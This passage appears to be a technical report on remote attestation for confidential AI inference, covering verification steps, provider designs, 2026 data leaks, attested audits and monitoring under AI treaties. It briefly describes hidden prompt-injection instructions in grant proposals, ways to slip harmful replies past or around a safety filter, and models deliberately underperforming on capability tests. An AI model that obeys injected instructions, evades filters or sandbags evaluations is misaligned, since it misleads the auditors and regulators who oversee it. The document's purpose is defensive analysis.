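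A forger with a stolen key could serve a smaller model indefinitely if the clinic never rechecked the summaries. If the test is reliable, rechecking would catch the forger after about 40 false summaries on average. A failed recheck would also give the clinic a reason to ask the manufacturer to investigate whether a key was stolen and revoke it.

If the provider serves a whole-number model, it can instead supply proofs for the 10 sampled answers, which would take about 33 minutes of GPU time at the rate calculated above. The clinic would then not need a second copy of the model.

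Neither version stops a thief from reading the note. The thief can run the right model, return correct summaries and copy every note, and all the rechecks and proofs will still succeed.

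## Checking a live AI service step by step

Rechecks and proofs come after the model has read the note, so they can't keep the note private. The clinic's software therefore has to decide whether to trust the rented machine before it sends anything. No person supervises that decision, so the clinic has to choose in advance what the software does when a check fails.

### The order of the checks

| Step | How a failure shows | Response |
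|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the policy | The software finds no policy, or one with a bad signature or an old date | Refuse |
| 2. Send a nonce | The evidence contains a different nonce or arrives too late | Refuse, then retry with a new nonce |
| 3. Check signatures and revocation | A signature is invalid, the certificates lead to an unknown root, or a revocation list names the chip | Refuse; if only the list is unavailable, use a recent copy and warn |
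| 4. Judge firmware versions | A version is below the clinic's minimum | Refuse if the old version exposes data; otherwise warn and set a deadline |
| 5. Match measurements to published code | The value is not on the approved list | Refuse |
| 6. Match the weights and settings | A hash differs from the published model's | Refuse |
| 7. Confirm the key in use | The connection's key is not the one in the report data | Refuse |
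| 8. Send the note | The summary comes back without a valid receipt | Withhold the summary and warn |

The order matters because later checks depend on earlier ones. The clinic can't rely on a measurement if the report is unsigned, or if the firmware that signed it has a known flaw and may have signed a false measurement. The measured program hashes the weights, so the clinic has to approve the program before it can trust the hash. The clinic checks the key last because the key has to belong to the machine that passed the other checks.

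Without a policy, the software can confirm only that the evidence is genuine. Prem, a company that sells confidential inference, warns that a valid signature from the manufacturer does not show that the measured software is an approved release. Its verifier rejects evidence that lists the same GPU twice, so an operator can't present one protected GPU as two.

*Remote Attestation*, by the AI company Cohere, shows how its commercial service Model Vault Encrypted carries out these steps. The service runs models in TEEs, and a small Cohere program on the customer's side does the checking. If the service runs on AMD processors, the program sends the nonce, checks AMD's certificates itself and uses NVIDIA's online service to check the GPU. If the service runs on Intel processors, the program accepts a token from Intel's verification service that stays valid for a few minutes. In both cases, the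 program then encrypts each request to a key from inside the TEE, so the load balancer can forward the request but not read it.

Cohere writes that the result reflects the machine's current state, but that isn't true of the launch measurement.

### Refusing and warning

The software should refuse to send the note whenever a failed check could expose it. A warning isn't enough, because a clinician with a patient waiting will click past it, and a note sent to the wrong machine can't be recalled. The software should also refuse if the weights are wrong, since a summary from a smaller model could harm the patient even if the note stays private. Failures that leave time to act can produce a warning instead, which should go to whoever manages the clinic's computers.

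A stricter age limit on revocation lists improves security but makes outages more disruptive. Suppose the manufacturer's server is down 0.1 percent of the time, or about nine hours a year. If the software requires a fresh list, the clinic loses the service for those nine hours. Accepting lists up to a day old keeps the service running through most outages, but the clinic could then send a full day's 400 notes to a chip that the manufacturer revoked that morning. A one-day limit seems reasonable in normal times, and the clinic can shorten it when researchers publish a new attack.

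The software also has to distinguish a failed check from an ordinary fault. Prem's programs report an attestation error both when the service rejects the customer before attestation begins, for instance because of an invalid password, and when attestation itself fails. The first is harmless and the customer can fix it. If staff see the same message for both, they will learn that it usually means a bad password and may switch the check off. Prem has a setting for this, but tells customers not to use it for work they describe as attested. The clinic should remove that option from the version its staff use.

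Prem advises customers to log each decision with its time, policy version, hardware identity and reason, but never the prompts, responses or keys. If the clinic later learns that someone stole a chip's key, it can use this log to find which notes went to a machine with that chip's identity.

### Updates and many machines

An update to the serving program changes its measurement, so step 5 fails until the clinic's policy includes the new value. Cohere publishes new policies as signed releases, and Cohere's program on the customer's side installs a release after checking its signature and its entry in a public log. This avoids interruptions, but it lets Cohere decide what the clinic accepts. Outsiders could find a bad release in the log, but by then the clinic may have sent notes to a program that the release approved.

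The clinic could instead wait until an independent auditor approves each release. That delays urgent fixes, and the auditor has to keep up with the releases. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes one such auditor, teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, a company that hosts open models in TEEs. Teemoon has reviewed every NEAR AI image since July and published the reviews, dozens so far, or more than one a week.

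The policy also has to drop old measurements. If the clinic still accepts last month's measurement, an operator can go back to running last month's program, with any flaw that the update fixed. Both measurements have to be valid during a gradual update, so the old one needs an expiry date.

A single check at the start of a contract is not enough, because the machine can be altered later. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a flaw in the company's cloud interface that let an attacker add a malicious start-up script to customers' confidential virtual machines. The script may have read decrypted settings, which often include passwords. By Phala's timeline, the company learned of the problem from a customer more than 16 hours after the first confirmed change. If the measurement covers start-up scripts, a client that repeats the check at every connection will refuse the altered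 machine.

Large services run one model on many machines. If one of 50 machines is misconfigured, the clinic checks only the first machine it reaches, and the load balancer spreads requests evenly, then 8 of the clinic's 400 notes a day go to the misconfigured machine. Encrypting each note to the key of a machine that has passed the check stops any other machine from reading it. If several machines share a key, the clinic has to trust the program that controls which machines get it. Prem reuses a successful result for 30 seconds and sends a session number with each request to link the request to the attested machine, but says that this does not prove every detail of how its servers distribute work.

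If the service uses a gateway, the clinic has to check that too. Phala says its own gateway, which runs in a TEE, sees the readable text. Phala tells customers with regulated data to confirm that the gateway verified the model service behind it and that this verification was mandatory. The gateway's report also includes source-code labels, but Phala calls these an aid to inspection, so the clinic still has to match the measurement.

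### The program that does the checking

The clinic's software reads the note before encrypting it and also checks whether the evidence is sufficient. If the provider wrote that software, the clinic is again trusting the provider, because one altered update could make the software accept any machine or send a second copy of the note elsewhere.

Cohere argues that customers don't have to take its word for anything, because the server software is open and reproducible and the check runs on their own computers. But Cohere also writes the program that does the check, and does not list it among the open, reproducible parts. Intel lets customers verify that its cloud verification service ran unmodified code, but this doesn't protect them from false results produced by the program on the clinic's computers.

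A web page is the worst place to run the check, because the provider can send one visitor a different page and leave no copy of it. An installed program is better, since the clinic can keep one version, compare its hash with the published one, and have someone inspect it. A verifier written by someone other than the provider is better still. The clinic should still test it by changing one byte of the evidence and confirming that the verifier sends nothing.

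On phones, the problem is partly unavoidable because Apple's operating system and Meta's WhatsApp handle the user's text before any request leaves the phone. A malicious version of either could copy the text without involving the server. Attestation still helps protect these users from intruders and rogue employees at the data center, who don't control the software on the phone.

### Apple, Google, Meta and NEAR AI

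Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs requests that are too demanding for Apple's devices. Google's Private AI Compute does the same for features on Google's phones, and Meta's Private Processing does it for WhatsApp. Apple described its design in 2024, and Google and Meta described theirs in 2025. NEAR AI is the closest of the four to what the clinic needs because it sells access to open models.

| | Apple | Google | Meta | NEAR AI |
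|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple's own server chips | AMD processors and Google's TPUs | AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs | Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs |
| What the hardware measures | The server's software release | The programs on trusted machines | The virtual machine's image | The virtual machine's image and configuration |
| What the company publishes | A log of releases, the software images and some source code | A technical description and the source code of its attestation software | Approved measurements, in a log that an outside company keeps | Code, dependencies and configurations |
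| Who checks | The user's device | The user's device | The WhatsApp app | The customer's software, and volunteers |
| What outsiders cannot inspect | The chips and most of the source code | The TPU platform and Google's cluster software | The app's source code and the production kernel's patches | The chip makers' closed firmware |

**Apple** has the strictest rule for step 5. A device encrypts its request only to servers whose measurement appears in the public log, and Apple has promised to publish each release's software image within 90 days. Researchers can run these releases on their own computers with demonstration models. Another company's relay hides the user's identity and makes it harder to direct a chosen person to a compromised server. But Apple makes the chips, runs the servers and writes the software on the device, so no other manufacturer signs any part of the chain. As a partial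 remedy, Apple has an outside observer monitor the inspection of new servers. It also offers up to $1 million for reports of serious flaws.

Google relies on its own TPUs, for which no other company provides reference values. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system between April and September 2025. It found that the timing of messages through the relay could reveal a user's identity under some conditions, and that three flaws in the attestation software could let an attacker interrupt the service. Google considered the timing leak a low risk because many people use the relay at once, and said it was working on fixes. NCC Group concluded that the design limits outsiders' access well but cannot stop Google from reading the data if the company as a whole decides to.

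Meta commissioned the most informative review. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity flaws that could have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees. In one, the virtual machine loaded a configuration file after the hardware had taken the measurement. A malicious employee could have added a line to the file that made Linux load an extra library at startup. The measurement would still have matched while the employee's code ran beside the model. Meta has fixed this flaw, and Trail of Bits advises never trusting data outside the measurement. The relay attack on the connection was still possible in September, according to the researchers who found it.

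NEAR AI publishes enough for outsiders to repeat most of the procedure, but few professionals have done so. Both its service and Phala's run on dstack, which is open source and was audited in 2025. Miller found no other professional audits of this software. Volunteers do most of the checking. *Is private inference real yet?* automatically tests many providers' models and reports separate results for the nonce, the key, the GPU and the machine behind any gateway. A model passes only if it passes every check its design requires. An auditor would still need to check reproducible builds and who controls the keys, which the tests leave out.

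Volunteer reviewers also miss flaws. Venice, which resells access to such services, encrypts the customer's question so that only the attested machine can decrypt it. But the key for encrypting the answer was sent outside that encryption, and Venice's server rewrote it on every request. An insider could substitute their own key and read the answer. By also adding an instruction to repeat the whole conversation, they could read that too. Volunteers didn't notice this in four reviews of the code, including one by Miller. The clinic therefore has to confirm the keys for both the note and the summary in step 7.

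Kang and colleagues audited six TEE systems for AI inference and found nine recurring types of failure. Some verifiers approved services that were running the wrong model, or approved services without checking the generation settings. Others had no evidence that the CPU and the GPU had worked on the same request. All of these failures belong to steps 3 and 6, which a hurried developer can skip without causing a visible fault.

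### The broken promises of November 2026

Most providers promise zero data retention instead of offering attestation. On November 19, *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported evidence from the security company Dragos that several providers had not protected requests covered by that promise.

*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November. Each prompt contained unique web links and working passwords for empty cloud accounts. If anyone opened a link or tried a password, Dragos knew which prompt that person had read, without needing access to the providers' machines. The researchers found intruders at three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. At one of them, the thief took every request that Dragos sent during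 a few short periods in late October and tested some of the passwords within hours.

Other leaks happened without a break-in. The news site anoni.net reports that sellers on one marketplace could read customers' prompts by switching on their logs (*OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件*, 2026). Some sellers appeared to be individuals with home internet connections. A Chinese AI lab's systems also collected links from more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models. The lab MiniMax then acknowledged that its security software had saved links from forwarded requests and opened some of them, including links from requests marked for zero retention. It turned off the mechanism on the routes it had identified and deleted the saved links.

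OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company responded by removing three providers and withdrawing the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the addresses where providers offer particular models. OpenRouter included some of these endpoints only as a precaution, so not all 125 are proven failures. It found no breach of its own systems. It will repeat Dragos's tests, look for providers that pass requests on to third parties, and require validation before it restores a label.

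Two of that month's incidents involved services that do use TEEs. According to Miller, Phala was apparently among the three providers that OpenRouter removed. An attacker had got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, and the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. An outside developer had reported similar problems before.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a different failure, in which an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models. The attacker could have read requests on one server on November 8, including confidential ones. Miller explains that SGLang has a function for updating weights that can also run code. An administrator's password should protect this function, but NEAR AI had never set one. A second flaw, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let the attacker reach an administrative function from outside.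 In a public review in August, teemoon had noted the missing password but missed both steps that made the attack possible.

### What attestation would have caught

| Incident | Would the clinic's procedure have protected the note? |
|---|---|
| Intruders at ordinary hosting companies | Yes, if the model ran in a TEE and the intruder stayed outside it |
| Marketplace sellers reading their logs | Yes, because an ordinary computer cannot produce a valid report |
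| MiniMax's link collection | Only if the collecting software ran outside the TEE, or an auditor found it in the approved program |
| Phala's server in developer mode | Yes, if the evidence covered that mode and came from the machine that served the clinic |
| The flaw in NEAR AI's software | No, because the program matched its measurement |

Attestation would have helped most against the sellers. A seller using an ordinary home computer could not have presented a report for approved software, so the clinic's program would have refused at step 3. A seller who owned a genuine TEE could still have attacked its memory with cheap equipment, so the clinic would also need its list of approved chips.

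According to Kang, the software company Notion disclosed that its supplier Fireworks AI had kept data despite a contractual promise of zero retention. The consequences spread when an intruder breached Fireworks. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists Notion, Cursor and Uber among the affected companies. Attestation could have exposed the retention only if Fireworks had published its program and someone had read the part that stored data.

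The NEAR AI case is the most useful warning for the clinic because the service did much of what this procedure requires. Its code and configurations were public, and the hardware worked. Anyone could see that a password was missing, but it takes an experienced attacker or auditor to recognize what that makes possible. The clinic should therefore ask who last reviewed the approved image and whether that person tried to break into it. Formal proofs of the kind Kang is developing would rule out whole classes of such flaws, but they can't yet cover a program as large as SGLang.

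Like any API router, OpenRouter would have to either do most of the checking for its customers or forward requests that customers had already encrypted for an attested machine.

Dragos's bait remains useful alongside attestation because it works against any provider and does not depend on a hardware key. The clinic could send invented patient notes containing a unique link. But bait reveals a thief only if the thief uses it. If a thief copies one hour of traffic and the clinic sends one bait note at a random time that day, the chance that the thief copies the note is about 4 percent.

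### Which services offer attested inference

As of early December 2026, Apple, Google and Meta use attested inference for features in their own products, and Cohere sells it to businesses. NEAR AI, Phala, Tinfoil and Prem sell it to any developer. Miller estimates that TEE-based providers process at most 0.5 percent of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handles each day.

OpenAI and Anthropic offer zero data retention as a policy, but Kang points out that customers get no evidence that the software enforces it. The same is true of MiniMax and Fireworks. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference. Anthropic has published designs, including the guide with Pattern Labs, but a design doesn't give customers a report to check. The clinic can get attested inference today for its open 70-billion-parameter model, but it has to rely on a contract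 if it wants the best model from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models are among the strongest available.

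## Using attestation in safety audits and regulation

A clinic that uses an open model can have someone download the weights and repeat any published safety test, but with a closed model it has to rely on a published score. The developer won't share the weights because anyone who copies them has the product, and the auditor won't share the test questions because the developer could train the model on them. The clinic wants to know whether the score came from the same model that answers its requests today.

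Without attestation, a developer that runs an auditor's test sees the questions and could test a more cautious model than the one it sells. The developer can also read the questions if the auditor sends them to its ordinary service, and can answer them with a special model. A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets the two sides run the test on a machine that neither can see inside.

### Testing a secret model with a secret test

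Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a protocol for this:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test, which consists of the questions and a program that asks and grades them.
2. A TEE starts from a public image, creates a key pair and publishes an attestation report containing the public key.
3. The developer checks the report and encrypts the weights so that only this TEE can decrypt them. The auditor does the same with the test.
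4. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and produces a single overall score.
5. The hardware signs a report that binds the hashes of the model and the test to the score. The TEE publishes the report in a transparency log and shuts down.
6. Later, a TEE that serves the model to users downloads this report and refuses to load weights with a different hash.
7. A user sends an encrypted prompt and gets back the answer with a new report, which covers the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

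The report in step 7 is a receipt with the score added. Suppose the log records a score of 97 for the weights with hash 5e20… on the test with hash b713…. If the clinic's receipt also lists 5e20…, the same model scored 97 and wrote the summary. If the developer has retrained the model since the audit, the receipt will list a different hash, which has no score in the log.

The sandbox is necessary because neither side trusts the other's code. Without it, the test program could copy the weights, and the model's code could change its own score. Because only one score leaves the TEE, a malicious test can leak little information.

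The paper's pseudocode for step 5 signs only the two hashes, while the text also includes the score. Developers should follow the text, because if the score is unsigned, someone could publish a genuine report with a better score than the real one.

Some TEEs are too small for a full model, so the protocol optionally has a TEE compress the weights and sign the hashes of both versions. The developer can then serve the full model and cite the audit of the compressed copy. This is the weakest part of the design, because the hashes prove where the copy came from but not that the two versions behave alike. The clinic should ask for an audit of the exact weights it uses.

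### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compressed to four bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, the news-summary test XSum, and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to get around a model's safety training.

| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | Ordinary machine, 4 cores | L40S GPU, uncompressed model |
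|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for the ordinary machine without the enclave. According to the paper's table, the enclave costs 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the difference comes from running a language model without a GPU. The enclave also needs a larger rented machine, which doubles the hourly price. The protection itself adds little, slowing the model by about 10 percent. The team expects a version with protected GPUs to cost as little as five times the baseline. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of a few percent on B200 GPUs, which suggests that it could cost far less.

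A short toxicity test can establish little. Of 500 replies, 12 were toxic in the enclave and 13 on the GPU, which is no evidence of a difference.

The team relies on memory encryption to stop physical attackers, but Nitro does not encrypt memory, so the developer has to trust Amazon with the weights. The team suggests repeating the audit on TEEs from several manufacturers so that readers can choose which report to believe. But every additional TEE receives the weights and the questions, so a flaw in any one of them could expose both.

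### Claims about training data, accuracy and fairness

A regulator may want to know more than a test score, such as who is represented in the training data. In property attestation, a TEE runs a small measuring program and signs the result together with the hashes of the model and data. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, built such a system on Intel SGX. It defines attestations for the following claims:

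- The training data contain a stated share of some group.
- The model came from this dataset and these training settings.
- The model has a stated accuracy on a named test set.
- Its decisions differ by a stated amount between two groups.
- It has a stated accuracy on inputs that someone has altered to mislead it.
- It produced this output from this input.

For fairness, the example in the paper is the gap in refusal rates:

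d = |P(refusal for group A) − P(refusal for group B)|

Suppose a model decides which patients get a home visit and refuses 30 percent of women and 24 percent of men. The report then certifies that the refusal rates differ by d = 0.06 on a test set identified by its hash. Someone still has to judge whether 0.06 is acceptable, whether the test set resembles the clinic's patients, and whether equal refusal rates are the right goal if one group is sicker. The paper defines the fairness and robustness attestations but gives no timings for them.

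The hash of the weights connects these claims to each other and to the clinic's receipt.

Chantasantitam and colleagues extended the idea to language models in PAL\*M, which runs on Intel TDX with an H100. The table shows the added time as a percentage of the time the same job takes without attestation. PAL\*M mostly reports it as a percentage of the total time, including attestation, which gives smaller figures.

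| Claim | System and test | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| Make-up of the training data | Laminator, census records and face photographs | 0.4% and 2.1% |
| Make-up of the training data | PAL\*M, a large collection of books | 0.02% with the data in memory, 74% from disk |
| Training on this dataset | Laminator, six small classifiers | At most 0.3% |
| Fine-tuning from a named model | PAL\*M, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% in memory, 1.4% from disk |
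| Accuracy on a named test | Laminator, six small classifiers | At most 0.35% |
| Score on MMLU | PAL\*M, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% in memory, 13% from disk |
| Source of the answers in a 50-question chat | PAL\*M, Llama-3.1-8B | 13% |

The relative overhead of reading from disk varies by job because PAL\*M hashes each record as the program reads it, which takes about 2.5 milliseconds for any job. Fine-tuning spends 311 milliseconds on a record, so hashing adds little by comparison. Hashing matters more when counting an attribute, which takes only 3.75 milliseconds per record, but a developer has to do that only once per dataset.

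Attesting single answers is slow for a similar reason. PAL\*M's single-prompt test with the Llama model took 43 seconds instead of 15, mostly because the system hashed the whole model. Laminator's smallest classifier took 30 milliseconds instead of 0.75 when the hardware produced a report for each answer. Signing each answer with a key that the hardware had attested once, the method used for receipts, would reduce this to about 1.6 milliseconds.

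As with any attestation, a bug in the measured code can invalidate the claim. Duddu and colleagues give the example of a training method meant to protect individuals' privacy. The attestation report shows that the developer used the method, but not that the code implements it correctly.

### Proof that a filter ran

An audit describes a model at one time, so a developer who changes a product every week would need a new audit after every change. Such a developer may prefer to prove that each reply passed a known safety filter. The proof-of-guardrail system by Jin and colleagues does this for AI agents whose developers want to keep their prompts secret. The measured program contains the public filter, loads the private agent after launch, and controls everything that goes into and out of the agent. For each request, the TEE signs a report containing the program's measurement and a hash of the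 request and the reply.

On AWS Nitro Enclaves, the system increased response times by 34 percent on average. An attestation report took about 100 milliseconds to produce and 5 to check. The enclave keeps all of the filter's software in memory, which raised the machine's rental price 18.5-fold, from about one cent an hour to 19.2 cents, but this is still cheap for a business.

The filter's accuracy is a bigger problem. Llama Guard 3 missed almost half of the unsafe messages, as described earlier, and 41 percent of the messages it flagged as unsafe were safe. The second filter in the experiments, a fact checker called Loki, missed 19 percent of false statements. A clinic should therefore ask for a filter's error rates along with the proof that it ran.

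Jin and colleagues also describe two ways a developer could cheat. Because the filter is public, the developer can test harmful replies against a private copy until one gets through, then deliver that reply with a valid proof. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might also bypass the filter, since the TEE does not measure the agent. To prevent this, the program could accept only text, such as prompts, from the developer.

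In the experiments, both the Llama Guard filter and the agent's own model ran on outside services, so the proof covers the program that called the filter but not the filter's weights. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust those services. A clinic that does not trust them would need the filter to run in an attested machine too.

### Grant applications scored by a model

Public agencies face the same conflict between secrecy and accountability. An agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals has reason to hide the scoring rubric, because applicants would otherwise write for the model. A rejected applicant wants evidence that the agency applied its declared rubric to the whole proposal. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes the following procedure:

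1. Before the round, the agency signs a list of hashes for the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software, and puts it in a transparency log. It then can't change the rules unnoticed.
2. Software converts each proposal to plain text and looks for hidden instructions, such as white text that tells the model to give the maximum score. It records what it finds instead of silently deleting it.
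3. A TEE scores the proposal and signs a bundle that contains the scores and the hashes of the proposal, the model and the rubric.
4. A human panel reads the proposal and the scores, makes the decision, and records where it disagreed with the model.
5. If an applicant appeals, an independent auditor compares the bundle with the submitted file and the published list.

The applicant learns that the agency used the rubric it had committed to, but an auditor has to read the rubric to judge whether it is reasonable. The conversion in step 2 happens outside the TEE, so the auditor also has to repeat it. The paper recommends that an independent body keep the list of approved hashes, since an agency that keeps its own list has a conflict of interest. The paper reports no prototype or measurements, so the cost and reliability of the screening are unknown.

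### Monitoring by regulators and under treaties

Attestation could help regulators prevent dangerous uses of AI without reading users' conversations, which would amount to mass surveillance. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a scheme in which a regulator approves a serving program that controls access, filters requests and logs how much computing each request used. Every machine then attests that it runs this program, and the regulator checks the attestations and the program's source code.

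A post from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, argues that using attestation in regulation is easier than it sounds because companies already build attestation systems to sell privacy. Regulators could use the same reports that customers' software checks.

International agreements would need more than attestation. In the scheme the post describes, AI companies declare what their chips are doing, and inspectors check that the declarations are accurate, complete and consistent with the agreed rules. Attestation can help show that a declared machine ran the declared model with the required filter, but it can't reveal undeclared machines.

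*Beyond Training*, a September 2026 study, rates twenty ways to govern AI systems in use. The existing thresholds it surveys, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, depend on the computing power used for training, and none imposes duties on inference. Its ratings for the methods closest to attestation are:

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Reports of test results, without cryptographic proof | Deployable now |
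| Signed tool calls and reasoning steps | Deployable now |
| Inference inside an attested TEE | Near-term, roughly 2 to 3 years |
| A hardware-backed certificate for each output | Needs research, roughly 5 to 10 years |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Needs research, roughly 5 to 10 years |
| Test results with cryptographic proof | Needs research, roughly 5 to 10 years |

Some of these ratings look too pessimistic. They are based on the products of four large providers, while several smaller companies already sell attested inference. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues had produced attested test results a year earlier, although only for a small model. FlashProve and Sable, published two months after the study, have also greatly reduced the computation needed for zero-knowledge proofs. The ratings also depend partly on judgment. A second rater checked seven of the twenty methods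 and rated two of them one step less favorably.

The study makes a good case for using attestation to detect when companies retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Retraining can disable safety behavior that the developer trained into the weights, but it also changes the weights' hash.

### When a government is the adversary

*Beyond Training* also rates each method against different adversaries. Against a government that runs the AI system itself, it rates seventeen of the twenty methods as inadequate and three as offering partial protection: attested TEEs, signed tool calls and limits on the number of requests.

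The study's main reason is that most of the methods depend on a cooperative provider, while such a government can run the system on its own machines. Attested TEEs do better because they rely on cryptography, but a government can also attack the hardware. Locked cages and cameras can stop an employee from attaching equipment to a server, but not a government that controls the building. The attacks on memory described earlier cost under $1,000. The proposed remedies mostly rely on a trustworthy data center, but under a treaty the data center may belong to the party being inspected.

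AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies, so a rival government would have to trust that the US government had not obtained their root keys and used them to forge attestation reports. Gloria Z considers it probably unacceptable to rely only on manufacturers from one country, and sees the difficulty of auditing hardware as the biggest obstacle. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra would let every party inspect the circuit design, but inspectors would still need evidence that the manufactured chips match it. Requiring signatures from several independent parties would also make forgery harder.

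**Undeclared computation.** A host can start another virtual machine next to the attested one, and neither can see the other. Even a small hidden share adds up. Suppose a data center has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and secretly uses 1 percent of them:

100 GPUs × 10¹⁵ operations per second = 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁴ operations ÷ 10¹⁷ per second = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

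The hidden GPUs would take less than four months to reach 10²⁴ operations, a limit in the institute's proposed treaty. Inspectors could compare the declared work with the building's electricity use and network traffic, or repeat randomly chosen computations. They could also have a GPU run a quick calculation with the weights it is supposed to hold. If the weights are not in its memory, the answer comes too late. These checks apply only to buildings that inspectors know about, and Gloria Z lists a tight limit on hidden computing among the problems without a settled solution.

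An attested test can still miss a dangerous ability. Schnabl and colleagues cite research showing that language models can deliberately underperform on tests. A model that recognizes a test of dangerous abilities could fail on purpose, and the TEE would correctly sign the harmless-looking score. Attestation stops the developer from substituting another model for the test, but the audited model still sees the questions and can react to them. A poor test is a danger even when the model doesn't underperform on purpose, and keeping the questions secret makes the test's flaws harder to notice. Once the auditor retires a test, it can publish the questions. Anyone can then confirm that they match the logged hash, b713…, and judge whether a score of 97 meant much.
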